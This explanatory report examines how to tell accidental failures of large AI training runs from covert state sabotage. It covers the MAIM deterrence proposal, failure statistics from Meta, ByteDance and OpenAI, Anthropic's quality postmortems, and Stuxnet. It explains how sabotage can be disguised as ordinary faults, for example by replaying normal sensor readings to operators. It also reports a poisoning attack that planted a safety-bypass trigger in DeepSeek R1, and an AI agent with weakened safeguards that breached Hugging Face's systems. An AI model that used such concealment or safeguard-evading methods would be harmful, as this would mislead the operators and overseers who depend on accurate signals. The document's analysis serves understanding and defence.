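# Mistaking AI Training Failures for Foreign Sabotage, and Sabotage for Failure

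## What sabotage of AI training would mean, and the two ways to misjudge it

Developers build large artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. A training run, the computation that produces a model, can last for weeks or months, and it often breaks down because hardware fails and software contains errors. Since 2025, strategists in the United States have discussed the possibility that rival states might secretly sabotage one another's training runs to keep a competitor from gaining a decisive lead. If they did, the victim of a failed run would have to judge whether the cause was an accident or an attack. A government could wrongly blame a rival for a broken chip, or it could repair the damage from a real attack without suspecting one, as Iran at first did when the Stuxnet computer worm was wrecking its uranium centrifuges.

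### Training runs and checkpoints

The AI models behind chatbots consist largely of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training sets those numbers. In each step, the model receives a batch of text and predicts what comes next at every point in it. The software then works out how each weight should change to make the errors smaller, and changes all of them slightly. A large training run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times, with a new batch each time.

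No single chip could do the work in a reasonable time. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, and experts estimate that one leading model could need millions of chips by 2030. The usual arrangement splits each batch among groups of chips, and each group holds its own copy of the model. If there are N groups, and group i calculates a correction gᵢ from its share of the text, every copy then makes the same update:

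new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. No group can begin the next step until it has the average, and computing the average requires a contribution from every group, so one failed chip can leave thousands of working chips idle. If a chip keeps running but returns a wrong number, the error enters the average and reaches every copy of the model.

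Engineers recover from crashes by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the other values the software needs to resume training. The software saves these at regular intervals. After a crash, engineers remove the faulty machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. With a checkpoint every hour, a crash at a random moment loses half an hour of computation on average, plus the time it takes to restart.

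Checkpoints also limit what a saboteur can achieve, because crashing a run once gains the attacker very little. Lasting damage would require crashing the run repeatedly, destroying the checkpoints, or introducing an error so slight that the run continues and saves it into successive checkpoints. Repeated crashes and slow corruption also happen without an attacker, which would make them attractive to a saboteur.

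### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence built on such sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate the others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to prevent either outcome. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an early summary, says they "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race for dominance.

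MAIM is only loosely parallel to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a project before the project succeeds. The hostile act therefore comes first, and the victim has to decide how to respond.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible acts on an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. Espionage is at the bottom. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with data or weights, quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints, or make chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical strikes on the data centre, and finally wider hostilities between the states. A missile strike leaves little doubt about what happened, so the difficulty is mainly in diagnosing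 covert sabotage, because a training run that keeps losing chips looks much like any other large training run.

Commentators disagree about whether the scheme would work. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends it partly as feasible, because leading AI projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, and that the geopolitical rules of engagement are far less clear than they were in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), at the research organisation RAND, prefer to make the AI ecosystem more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Commentators also disagree about whether the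 threat works if the victim cannot tell who carried out the sabotage.

MAIM remains a proposal by private authors. No government appears to have declared publicly that it will sabotage a rival's training runs, or under what conditions it would. The nearest thing to a declared policy came from Iran in 2026, when it named eighteen large technology companies as legitimate military targets during its war with the United States and Israel. *Data Center Warfare* reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Meta were among them. But this was an open wartime threat against companies, and it set no limit on anyone's AI development.

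### How far the idea has moved since 2025

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes asks what follows for the United States and China if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. He does not forecast when it will arrive. He recommends that officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how Washington could intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China about AI and preparing to steal the technology if China builds it first.

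Stokes also suggests that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If planners come to share that view, covert sabotage will look like a low-risk option. But the view is a guess about how the victim would respond, and the victim may be responding to several failures at once, only some of which the attacker caused.

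Public attention went mostly to the more violent options. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures, up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres, and acknowledged that such strikes could lead to full-scale war. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, replied that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and hit targets in the United States. 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the exchange and adds that the two governments were then preparing their first formal bilateral talks on AI safety. Neither Stokes nor Hu was speaking for a government, so their exchange is evidence that people close to policy now discuss attacks on AI projects in detail, but little evidence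 of what either state would do.

By then Iran had attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit facilities in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The company's first statement, quoted in Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, said only that "objects" had hit a site in the United Arab Emirates and caused "sparks and fire". Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that by late the next day AWS was saying drones had directly struck two data centres in the Emirates, and another had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region suffered outages. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

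The strikes show that a state will attack this kind of infrastructure in wartime. The fires were clearly not accidental, so the strikes raised no question of diagnosis. Some doubt remained about whether the targeting was deliberate. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site deliberately for its supposed support of enemy military and intelligence work, and AWS declined to comment. The reported damage was to cloud services, and none of these accounts mentions the loss of a training run.

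### False alarms and missed attacks

When a run fails and nothing has exploded, the truth and the victim's judgement can combine in four ways.

| | Victim judges the failure accidental | Victim judges the failure deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **The failure was accidental** | Correct: engineers repair the fault and restart | **False alarm**: the victim may punish a state that did nothing |
| **The failure was sabotage** | **Missed attack**: the attacker keeps its access and can strike again | Correct: the victim can remove the attacker and consider a response |

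A covert saboteur wants the victim to miss the attack. A false alarm can happen without a saboteur, when a suspicious victim mistakes an ordinary fault for sabotage. The less evidence a government requires before it suspects sabotage, the fewer attacks it will miss and the more false alarms it will raise. Engineers often have no time to judge carefully whether a failure was sabotage. If they reload the checkpoint and continue without finding the cause, they have in effect treated the failure as an accident.

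The table covers only diagnosis, which is judging whether somebody caused the failure on purpose. Attribution, or judging who did it, needs different evidence. A victim can be right that an attack took place and still accuse the wrong state, especially if the attacker has planted clues that point elsewhere. How to respond is a separate, political decision. A government may say nothing even if it is certain who attacked it, and it can tighten its security without being certain that it was attacked.

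An incident in July 2026 shows that investigators can diagnose an attack without being able to attribute it, although it involved no training failure. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an intruder had entered through a malicious dataset and moved through its internal systems. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model powered the agent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, about a week later, OpenAI said the models were its own and that it had intentionally reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. Hugging Face had good evidence of an intrusion from the start, but anyone who had used it to accuse a foreign government in that first week would have been wrong.

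### A different error: misreading a rival's progress

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also discusses false positives and false negatives in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), but he applies them to a state judging whether a rival's AI programme is close to superintelligence. In his example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead, and starts sabotage operations, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. In his example of a false negative, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

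Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Outsiders can most easily count chips, computing power and data centres, but a better algorithm can partly replace these. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to confirm. Development is likely to be spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying on a rival to measure its progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods, so monitoring can itself worsen relations. Arnold argues that if each side suspects the other is about to attack on the basis of a guess, each has a reason to attack first.

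Arnold's observer has only fragments of intelligence from across a border, gathered before any attack. The victim of a failed run has much better evidence because it can examine its own logs and hardware after the event, but a covert attacker will have tried to make that evidence look ordinary.

One error can also lead to the other. Suppose the United States acted on the mistaken reading of the chip stockpile and covertly degraded a Chinese training run. The Chinese engineers would know that their project was an ordinary commercial one and might see no reason for anyone to attack it. They would then be more likely to blame the hardware and miss the attack.

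### The public record

Nobody has publicly documented a case of a state sabotaging an AI training run, or of a company or government wrongly blaming a state for a training failure.

A few examples come close to foreign sabotage of AI training. In 2025, a single researcher planted text on the open internet, guessing that AI companies would train on it. The text put a hidden trigger into DeepSeek's R1 model that let the researcher get past its safety restrictions. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites this case and an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion weights. Both show that outsiders can tamper with training with few resources. Neither was the work of a state, and a hidden trigger need not make a training run fail, so there may be no breakdown to diagnose.

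Mahmood's brief, published by the America First Policy Institute, is also the nearest thing to a public accusation. Its title accuses China of sabotage. Mahmood cites specific cases of theft, including the conviction of a former Google engineer in January 2026, but discusses deleting checkpoints, planting subtle bugs in training code and taking data centres offline only as things China might eventually do. The accusation of sabotage therefore goes beyond the evidence in the brief, but it gives some idea of whom part of Washington would suspect if an important American training run failed without explanation.

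The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A victim might mistake sabotage for a fault and have nothing to report, or recognise it and keep quiet. False alarms could also stay hidden if officials raised them in private and engineers later found the fault. Nobody can therefore count either error directly, and any estimate of their frequency has to start with how often training runs fail without an attack.

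## How large training runs fail without an attacker

A training run on many thousands of chips usually stops several times a day without anyone attacking it. In most cases an error message points to one machine, and software replaces that machine within minutes. Other failures leave much less evidence of their cause, and engineers never explain some of them.

### From crashes to disappointing models

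A crash is the easiest failure to explain. A chip, cable or program stops working, the software records an error, and the whole cluster halts. The chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and the network between them cause many crashes. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 failed training jobs, found that hardware faults were the most common cause, followed by mistakes in users' code or settings.

In a hang, the run stops making progress and no error appears. Often one machine is waiting for data that another never sent, and the software detects the problem only when a timer expires, which can take half an hour or more. Even then, the alarm can point to the wrong machine. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, drew on eleven months of records from two Meta clusters and called finding the cause of a failure "a challenging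 and noisy process". In one example, a machine that is working properly reports a timeout because a different machine is still stuck loading its data.

A slow machine does not stop the run, but it holds up all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3, speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock rates, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Background programs and network trouble can slow training far more. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a study in which they slowed it by about 35% on average. Software settings also matter. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a model with 102 billion weights whose developers expanded their cluster from 16 machines to 60 and saw the measured speed fall by 22%. They had to retune how the software divided the work to recover the lost speed. In the same project, correcting a mismatch between two number formats made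 training 13.7% faster.

Silent data corruption is harder to find, because the faulty chip keeps running and returns wrong results without reporting an error. Some chips have slight defects that the manufacturer's tests miss and that show up only under the heavy load of training. The effect depends on the size of the error. Suppose one of N groups of chips contributes a correction that is wrong by an amount e. After averaging, every copy of the model moves by ηe/N in the wrong direction, where η is again the step size. With a thousand groups, a modest error shrinks to a thousandth and is lost in the normal noise of training. But a single flipped bit can also make a number so large that the error is still huge after dividing by a thousand. The calculation may then produce a NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result, and engineers have to go back to a checkpoint. In either case,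 engineers cannot tell from the average which group supplied the wrong number.

There are few public counts of silent corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites two: Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. Both figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

Sudden jumps in training error are also ambiguous, because they can occur when nothing is broken. Training error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts its text, and it normally falls during training. A jump may come from a faulty chip, a bug, an odd batch of data, or updates to the model that are too large. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, lists such spikes among the instabilities that can arise from the complexity of the models themselves. Engineers commonly respond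 by skipping the data involved or adjusting the settings, and they have little reason to look further if the jump does not recur.

The hardest failure to explain is a finished model that is worse than its developers forecast, because there may be no event to investigate. The forecast could have been wrong, the data poor, or the code subtly broken for months. Fortune (2025) cited two former OpenAI employees who said that the company had intended the model it released as GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that the model never showed the expected leap in ability. In a company podcast, however, members of the team that trained it recalled that people liked the model much more than the team had expected (quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*). So insiders can disagree even about whether a model fell short.

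### How often a cluster fails

A simple calculation shows why large runs fail so often. Suppose each chip fails at random, independently of the others, once every T hours on average. In any given hour a chip then fails with probability of about 1/T, and N chips together produce N/T failures. The average time between failures is therefore

time between failures = T / N

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI trends, puts T at about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. With that value, the formula gives a failure every half hour for a cluster of 100,000 chips and every three minutes for a million chips.

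Epoch AI took its value of T from the Llama 3 run, which became the standard public benchmark in 2024. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours of training and dividing by 419 gives roughly 50,000 GPU-hours per unexpected interruption. This figure averages the whole cluster's unexpected interruptions over its GPUs, although some had nothing to do with a GPU. Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

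Meta's paper understates the share of interruptions caused by faulty GPUs. Its table lists 148 out of 419, which is 35.3%, but gives the share as 30.1%. The paper's figure for GPU problems of every kind, 58.7%, may be too low for the same reason. Later work, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), repeats the 30.1% figure. The error does not change the overall picture, but the counts are a better basis than the published shares for judging what mix of failures is normal.

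T also varies widely between clusters. *TrainMover* cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, where Epoch AI's value would predict about 49 hours. The failure rate can also change during a run. OpenAI's engineers said in the podcast that failures were frequent early in the life of a new generation of hardware and became much rarer later. A burst of failures in the first weeks on new chips would therefore be normal.

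Failures also cluster by chance, and a nervous official could easily mistake a cluster for the start of an attack. The Llama 3 run averaged 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day. If they had occurred independently at a constant rate, the chance of a day without any would have been less than one in two thousand. There would also have been about an even chance that at least one of the 54 days had fifteen or more, nearly twice the average. Real failures are not fully independent, since one bad machine can crash a run repeatedly, so clusters are probably more common than this.

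*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives more recent figures from a larger Meta cluster, with about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the run stopped about every two and a half hours, and T had risen to around 83,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes. Hardware still caused 78% of the interruptions, but faulty GPU computation, formerly the leading cause, had dropped to fourth place with 7.4%, because Meta had fixed particular faults and aggressively removed malfunctioning GPUs.

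Interruptions now cost developers less than their number suggests. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training in the Llama 3 run, and between 95% and 97% on the larger cluster. Much depends on how often the software saves checkpoints. If saving one takes c hours and the software saves one every t hours, the share of time lost is roughly

L(t) = c/t + Nt/(2T)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work the cluster has to repeat, which averages half an interval for each failure. The loss is smallest when t = √(2cT/N). For Llama 3, Epoch AI assumed that each save took about 2.5 seconds, which gives a best interval of about four minutes and a loss of 2.1%. When restarting loses so little work, idling thousands of chips to find out what went wrong often wastes more computing time than the failure did.

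### How ByteDance looks for the cause

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has described how its software handles that choice. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failure with a clear error signal | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| Hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
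| Slowdown | 442 | 0.8% |
| NaN value | 148 | 0.3% |
| Engineers stopped the job to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

The introduction to their paper gives somewhat lower totals of 38,236 failures with a clear signal and 5,948 without one. The second total seems to omit the 148 NaN incidents, but it is unclear why the first is lower. These counts cover the company's whole platform, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes them to a single three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. Wan and colleagues list only 175 resolved incidents for that run.

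Rare incidents took much longer to resolve than common ones. ByteDance's software dealt with the most common kind, an error in the GPU's computing software, in 93 seconds on average. Dealing with a NaN value took 71 minutes. In one case of silent corruption, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

A failure's symptoms did not reliably show its cause. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance traced 62 failures in which a program had tried to use memory it should not touch, and found that 41 came from engineers' own code and 21 from the infrastructure. Of 26 hangs, most came from the infrastructure, but 5 came from code.

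ByteDance's system therefore works through possible causes in a fixed order, starting with whatever it can check most cheaply:

1. While the run continues, it checks the network, the GPUs and the operating systems every few seconds. If a warning clearly identifies a machine, it removes the machine and restarts from a checkpoint.
2. If a failure has no obvious source, it pauses the run and tests the GPUs, then the connections inside each machine and between neighbouring machines.
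3. If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts.
4. If the run fails again, it undoes recent changes to the code.
5. If that does not help either, it repeats part of the training on small groups of machines to find the bad one.

The last step finds the faulty machine by grouping the machines in two different ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 is corrupting data. The software first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. It then regroups them by the remainder when each number is divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups. The method works best when a single machine is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent corruption.

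Few failures get as far as the group tests. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing machines after the first checks resolved 32.5% of failures, retrying resolved 22.7%, undoing code changes resolved 9.2%, and the group tests resolved 1.2%. The three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training.

That efficiency comes partly from not finding out exactly what happened. When a run hangs, the system may remove eight machines although only one or two are faulty, because restarting quickly matters more than identifying the faulty ones. Diagnostic tools can also miss problems or cause them. NVIDIA's diagnostic program caught only 70% of silent corruption at ByteDance, and in one case it slowed a run by removing a limit on the GPUs' clock speed. The sequence allows for human error, but it includes no step to check whether someone caused the failure deliberately.

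### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

In the podcast about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers described a fault that machine tests of this kind would not have found. The run crashed repeatedly, but only about once every hundred or thousand steps. In excerpts collected by Lockwood, one engineer calls the problem "something very easy to dismiss". The team could have kept the run going by restarting it, but decided on principle not to tolerate a crash it could not explain.

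At the time, the engineers had several open problems with apparently unrelated symptoms. They voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. According to Timewell, a secondary account, they first suspected their own more complicated code. The fault was in a basic function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The function accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory when it handled certain data along a code path that most users never reach. An engineer found the fault by reading through the unlikely paths, and one correction removed all the symptoms.

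None of these accounts establishes that the bug made the finished model worse, but they show how badly experienced engineers can misjudge a fault in their own system. One mistake in public software caused several simultaneous problems that might have looked like a coordinated attack. OpenAI had already built tools to tell hardware faults from data corruption and programming errors. Its engineers also had many false alarms, and one estimated that about half the runs that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

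### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Anthropic had problems with its Claude models, which were already in use and ran on three types of chip. Users had begun to complain that the answers were getting worse. The case is relevant to training failures because the company had trouble explaining the gradual loss of quality, and people outside it suspected the decline was deliberate.

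Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model, at first only 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour of 31 August. On 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers began to insert occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, new code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

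Anthropic corrected the routing error on 4 September, thirty days after it began, and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later. It reversed the faulty server setting after eight days. The compiler bug was the most confusing, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

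The company's regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Complaints surged on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

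Some users suspected that Anthropic was degrading its models on purpose to save money. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that the company answered this accusation directly. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic denied that it ever intentionally makes its models worse because of demand or for other reasons. The users had noticed a real problem before the company could explain it, but on Anthropic's account they were wrong about the motive. That account comes from the party under suspicion, but it is unusually specific. Anthropic also published code that outsiders could check, which a software engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) described as a way to reproduce the compiler bug.

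In a similar episode in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes, which had affected different users at different times. One was a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning. The company took more than a week to find and confirm it. Another was a deliberate decision to make the model think less by default so that users would get faster responses. Anthropic had announced this change inside the product and later reversed it. Users who suspected a deliberate reduction were therefore partly right. AI may shorten such investigations. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code with enough context, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

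### Faults that nobody explains

Engineers often learn which machine failed, or which change made the problem stop, without learning why. More than a fifth of the failures in ByteDance's largest jobs went away after a restart. ByteDance's software classes such faults as temporary when every test passes, so the label is a guess. Anthropic reversed the code change behind its compiler bug for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault in that model. On Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster, investigators traced 37 interruptions from NaN values and silent corruption to seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

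An investigation at OpenAI shows how much work a full explanation can take. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a series of seemingly impossible crashes in a service that finds data for ChatGPT. The engineers assumed that the crashes had a single cause, and they ruled out bad hardware because the crashes had occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. This was the reverse of the mistake over GPT-4.5, where one bug had looked like many. The engineers made progress only when they had ChatGPT write a program to sort a year's worth of crash records, which revealed two separate patterns.

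One set of crashes came from an error that had gone unnoticed in a free software library for more than 18 years. The error could cause a crash only if an interruption arrived during a gap of about a ten-billionth of a second. Interruptions came every hundredth of a second, so the chance of a crash was about one in 100 million each time the program passed through the gap. But a busy machine could pass through it 10,000 times a second, enough to cause a crash every few hours. OpenAI had not seen these crashes before because an unrelated change earlier in the year had made the old error dangerous. Anyone who looked only at the timing might have suspected recent tampering.

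The remaining crashes all came from one physical machine whose processor occasionally calculated wrongly. OpenAI took it out of service and the crashes stopped. Its engineers tested the machine for several weeks and could not reproduce the error.

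## Stuxnet and fast16, attacks that looked like faults

Engineers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz also faced faults they could not explain. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to slow Iran's nuclear programme, probably caused some of them in the late 2000s. Stuxnet damaged machines that often broke anyway. Older malware called fast16, which researchers disclosed only in 2026, made simulation software return wrong answers. Both attacks depended on the victim looking for an ordinary cause.

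### A plant that expected breakdowns

The plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, separate from the heavier ones. Iran's model, the IR-1, copied a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, according to *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems.

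Iran could build centrifuges faster than they crashed, so it designed the plant to tolerate failures. It linked the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system isolated it, and technicians replaced it while the rest kept running. Control-room screens showed working centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. Grey dots are visible even in official press photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit.

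The number of centrifuges that broke at Natanz in a normal year is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) give a failure rate of up to 10% a year, citing unnamed officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The plant held 8,692 centrifuges at its peak in November 2009, so a 10% rate would mean about 870 failures a year.

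### How Stuxnet kept the damage looking normal

A Dutch agent installed Stuxnet in autumn 2007, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day report *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The earlier of the two Stuxnet versions used in the attacks raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them to the control room in a loop throughout the attack. It also monitored the centrifuges' condition so that the attack could stop before too many failed together. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concludes that such an attack could damage many centrifuges while keeping losses low enough not to alarm the operators.

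Langner gives two reasons for the restraint. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed at once, Iranian engineers would have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. Iran also had plenty of replacements, with about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that destroying every working machine would have delayed Iran by no more than two years, about as long as the slow attack did.

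The 2009 version was cruder. About once a month it changed the speed of the rotors. In one attack it raised the speed by about a third for fifteen minutes, and in the next it slowed the rotors almost to a stop before bringing them back up. It suspended the plant's own control program during these attacks, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack, which looked right because the speed is normally constant. Unlike the earlier version, it did not replay recorded readings. Popular accounts often say it did, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

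But the rotors would have sounded wrong. In NPR's radio programme *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, the operators hear strange noises from the next room while their screens look normal. Langner writes only that staff should have been able to hear the change if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. There is no public evidence that anyone heard it.

### What the inspectors' counts show

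IAEA inspectors did not know about the malware, but they recorded the state of the cascades in their quarterly reports. The worst trouble was in the plant's module A26, which had 18 cascades. Centrifuges under vacuum usually keep spinning even when they are not enriching uranium.

| Date of count | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected or not under vacuum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
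| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. At a failure rate of 10% a year, a plant with 8,692 machines would lose about 214 in the 90 days between the November and January counts. But many of the machines were not yet spinning. In November only 36 cascades, or 5,904 centrifuges, were enriching or under vacuum, and those would lose about 146. If all 1,000 broke within the 90 days, the plant lost roughly five to seven times as many as normal. Over a full year the excess would have been much less obvious, because Iran would have replaced several hundred centrifuges anyway.

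The evidence for this calculation varies in quality. The inspectors could see which cascades were connected, but the claim that the removed centrifuges had broken is an inference, and the normal failure rate comes from anonymous officials. That rate may not describe an undisturbed plant. If the earlier version of Stuxnet was active from late 2007, it could have caused some of the breakages that people had come to regard as normal.

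Albright and colleagues also considered ordinary explanations. Iran might have filled module A26 with badly made centrifuges, or with the first ones it built from its own parts. But the older module next to it ran fairly well, and a manufacturing flaw would not explain why the centrifuges in A26 took so long to fail. The plant's output did not reveal the problem, because production of enriched uranium rose significantly during the same three months.

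The evidence linking Stuxnet to Natanz comes mainly from its code, which contained the normal frequency of the IR-1 centrifuge's motor to within one hertz and a maximum frequency that would spin the rotor close to the speed at which it would fly apart. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the particular power equipment Stuxnet looked for, and the IAEA did not know what equipment the plant used either.

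### What Iran believed, and when it admitted an attack

There is little direct evidence of what the engineers at Natanz thought. A well-known story says that managers first blamed bad parts, then blamed their own staff and dismissed some of them. NPR repeats the claim about dismissals without giving a source. Both accounts probably go back to American officials who spoke anonymously to David Sanger of *The New York Times*. Langner describes these sources as perhaps five to ten senior officials eager to boast about the operation. They could have known how the Iranians reacted only through intelligence, and they had an interest in making the attack sound clever. The accounts may be true, but nothing in the inspectors' data supports them.

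It would have been reasonable for Iranian engineers to blame the parts, because Iran bought much of its equipment through smugglers and foreign agencies had tampered with some of it before. Albright and colleagues cite a January 2010 *New York Times* report that a foreign intelligence operation had sabotaged power units Iran bought in Turkey. An engineer who suspected sabotage could therefore still have looked for it in the parts instead of the software.

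Langner thinks a thorough analysis of the traffic between the control computers could have exposed Stuxnet within hours, if Natanz used the monitoring software that Stuxnet also infected. But the engineers would first have needed a reason to suspect the computers. A former member of Iran's national computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed what foreign researchers were publishing.

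Side effects on unrelated computers, rather than the broken centrifuges, exposed Stuxnet about three years after the attack began. In 2007 someone had uploaded a sample of the earlier version to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, but no antivirus company understood it. The 2009 version could copy itself between computers. It spread to computers outside Natanz and, according to Zero Day, made some of them crash. VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, came across it in 2010.

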